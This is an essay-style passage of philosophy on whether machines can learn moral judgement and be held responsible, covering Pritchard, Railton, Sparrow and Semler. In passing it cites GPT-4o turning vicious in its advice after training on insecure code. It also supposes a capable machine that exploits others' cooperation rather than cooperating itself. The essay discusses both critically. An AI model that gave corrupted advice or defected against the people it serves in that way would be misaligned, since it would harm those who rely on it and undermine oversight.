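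Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* discussed approaching full moral agency in stages. Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, objected that the book left important questions about the machines' moral development unanswered. Because people entrust adults with serious responsibilities, they take great care over how children develop and hope that children will eventually become full moral agents. Pritchard asked whether anyone could give a comparable account of the moral education of a partly developed machine. Wallach and Allen had considered raising a machine as one raises a child, but that idea does not specify what the machine should learn or when.

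The question is still a good one, because a child can take on responsibility gradually, while a company can release a new model to millions of people on the same day. A child may, for example, look after a hamster some years before she minds her baby brother for an afternoon. But the lack of an upbringing would prove that machines can't learn moral judgement only if nothing else could teach it.

Railton's 2020 paper comes close to the account Pritchard wanted. Railton's aim is a machine that reliably notices ethically relevant features and responds to them appropriately. He argues that children acquire this ability largely through general learning. To predict what adults will do, an infant has to model what they want and believe. To decide whom to learn from, she has to notice how competent they are and how helpful they are to other people as well as to her. In doing so, she learns to see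 a situation from a standpoint other than her own, which moral judgement also requires.

Railton finds some support in polls of his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can beckon to a man across the track, so that he steps in front of the trolley and his death saves five people. In another, you can wave five workers off the track, but another worker sees you and steps onto it. You touch nobody in either case, and one person dies instead of five. Yet 60 to 70% of the students said you should not beckon, while 70 to 90% said you should wave. They also tended to say they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but most said waving would make no difference.

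Railton thinks the students were imagining what sort of person would do each action. The polls were informal, and he calls them only suggestive. If he is right, the students' verdicts draw on a general understanding of people, which a machine might also acquire by observing them.

Railton proposes starting a machine with curiosity and a willingness to trust and cooperate that experience can adjust. It could watch people and try to predict what they will do in the next second, then the next minute, and later work beside them as an apprentice. A self-driving car in a crowded holiday car park, for instance, would have to learn when to push forward and when to give way. A machine that could foresee results, represent other people's goals and regulate its own behaviour could make agreements and keep them. He thinks this doesn't require human-like feelings, because companies and governments do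 it without feelings of their own. But their members have feelings, as Semler notes, so they are an imperfect model for a machine.

Railton also hopes that ethical sensitivity learned in this way would be hard to remove without damaging the machine's intelligence, and he cites the wider problems of psychopaths as tentative evidence. This is the least convincing part of his case. GPT-4o could still write fluently and answer questions after training on insecure code had made its advice vicious. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that no community could work well if most of its members were like that. This gives a community a reason to want cooperative machines, but does not necessarily give a capable machine a reason to cooperate if it could live off everyone else's cooperation. Such a machine might not need anybody, whereas infants cooperate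 partly because they are helpless.

His proposal is a programme for research, and he says he has no expertise in how to build such a system. In the interview, he says that machines might acquire emotions, and that something like emotions could help protect a machine's moral core from manipulation.

### Judging well and being responsible

A three-year-old who refuses to jab her neighbour with a pencil has judged well, but nobody holds her responsible for her actions as they would an adult. Many adults are fully responsible for their actions and still judge badly. An argument that machines can't be responsible for their actions may therefore not show that they can't judge well, and vice versa.

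The clinical studies concern judgement and conduct. At most, they show that people without certain feelings learn badly, and a bad learner may still deserve blame. Graff's argument is about whether we could ever have grounds to trust a machine's judgement. Pritchard's question concerns both judgement and responsibility, since an upbringing teaches children to judge and gradually makes them answerable. Railton mainly tries to show that a machine could learn to judge. Someone could accept Railton's whole argument and still think it pointless to blame the machine for breaking an agreement.

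The strongest arguments about feelings and a personal stake concern responsibility. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. The doctors can probably keep the father alive for another ten years with a reduced quality of life, or let him die and use his organs to save three people. Adam enters the details into an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows the advice and sleeps well that night. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, though nobody would object to using an app to work out a mortgage. If Adam later comes to think the decision was wrong, the app can't feel remorse on his behalf.

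Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral decision belongs to a particular person, and that moral advice gets part of its authority from the life of whoever gives it. Guilt can't blight a machine's life and forgiveness can't transform it, so a machine can't stand behind its words as a person can. This is a serious reason to deny that machines meet the agency standard, but a much weaker reason to think their verdicts are wrong, because the app in Sparrow's example gives the same advice as the experts. Sparrow defends the further conclusion by arguing that shallowness is itself a way of being wrong about ethics. That seems true of Adam, who owed his father some thought. But if keeping his father alive is the right decision, an app's recommendation doesn't make it wrong.

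Semler disputes even the conclusion about responsibility. Suppose a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences harms someone, correctly explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible, and asks those who disagree to say what feelings would add. Some philosophers would answer that being responsible partly means being open to guilt and resentment, and Semler acknowledges that they won't be convinced. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, also from 2025, Semler argues that even if machines are genuine moral agents, people may have reason to insist that a human decide, because of the relationships and responsibility involved.

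If machines can learn to judge but can't answer for their judgements, somebody else has to answer for them. Sparrow assigns the responsibility to the designers or users, even for situations they could not anticipate. He thinks that may be a strong reason not to use the machine when the stakes are high enough.
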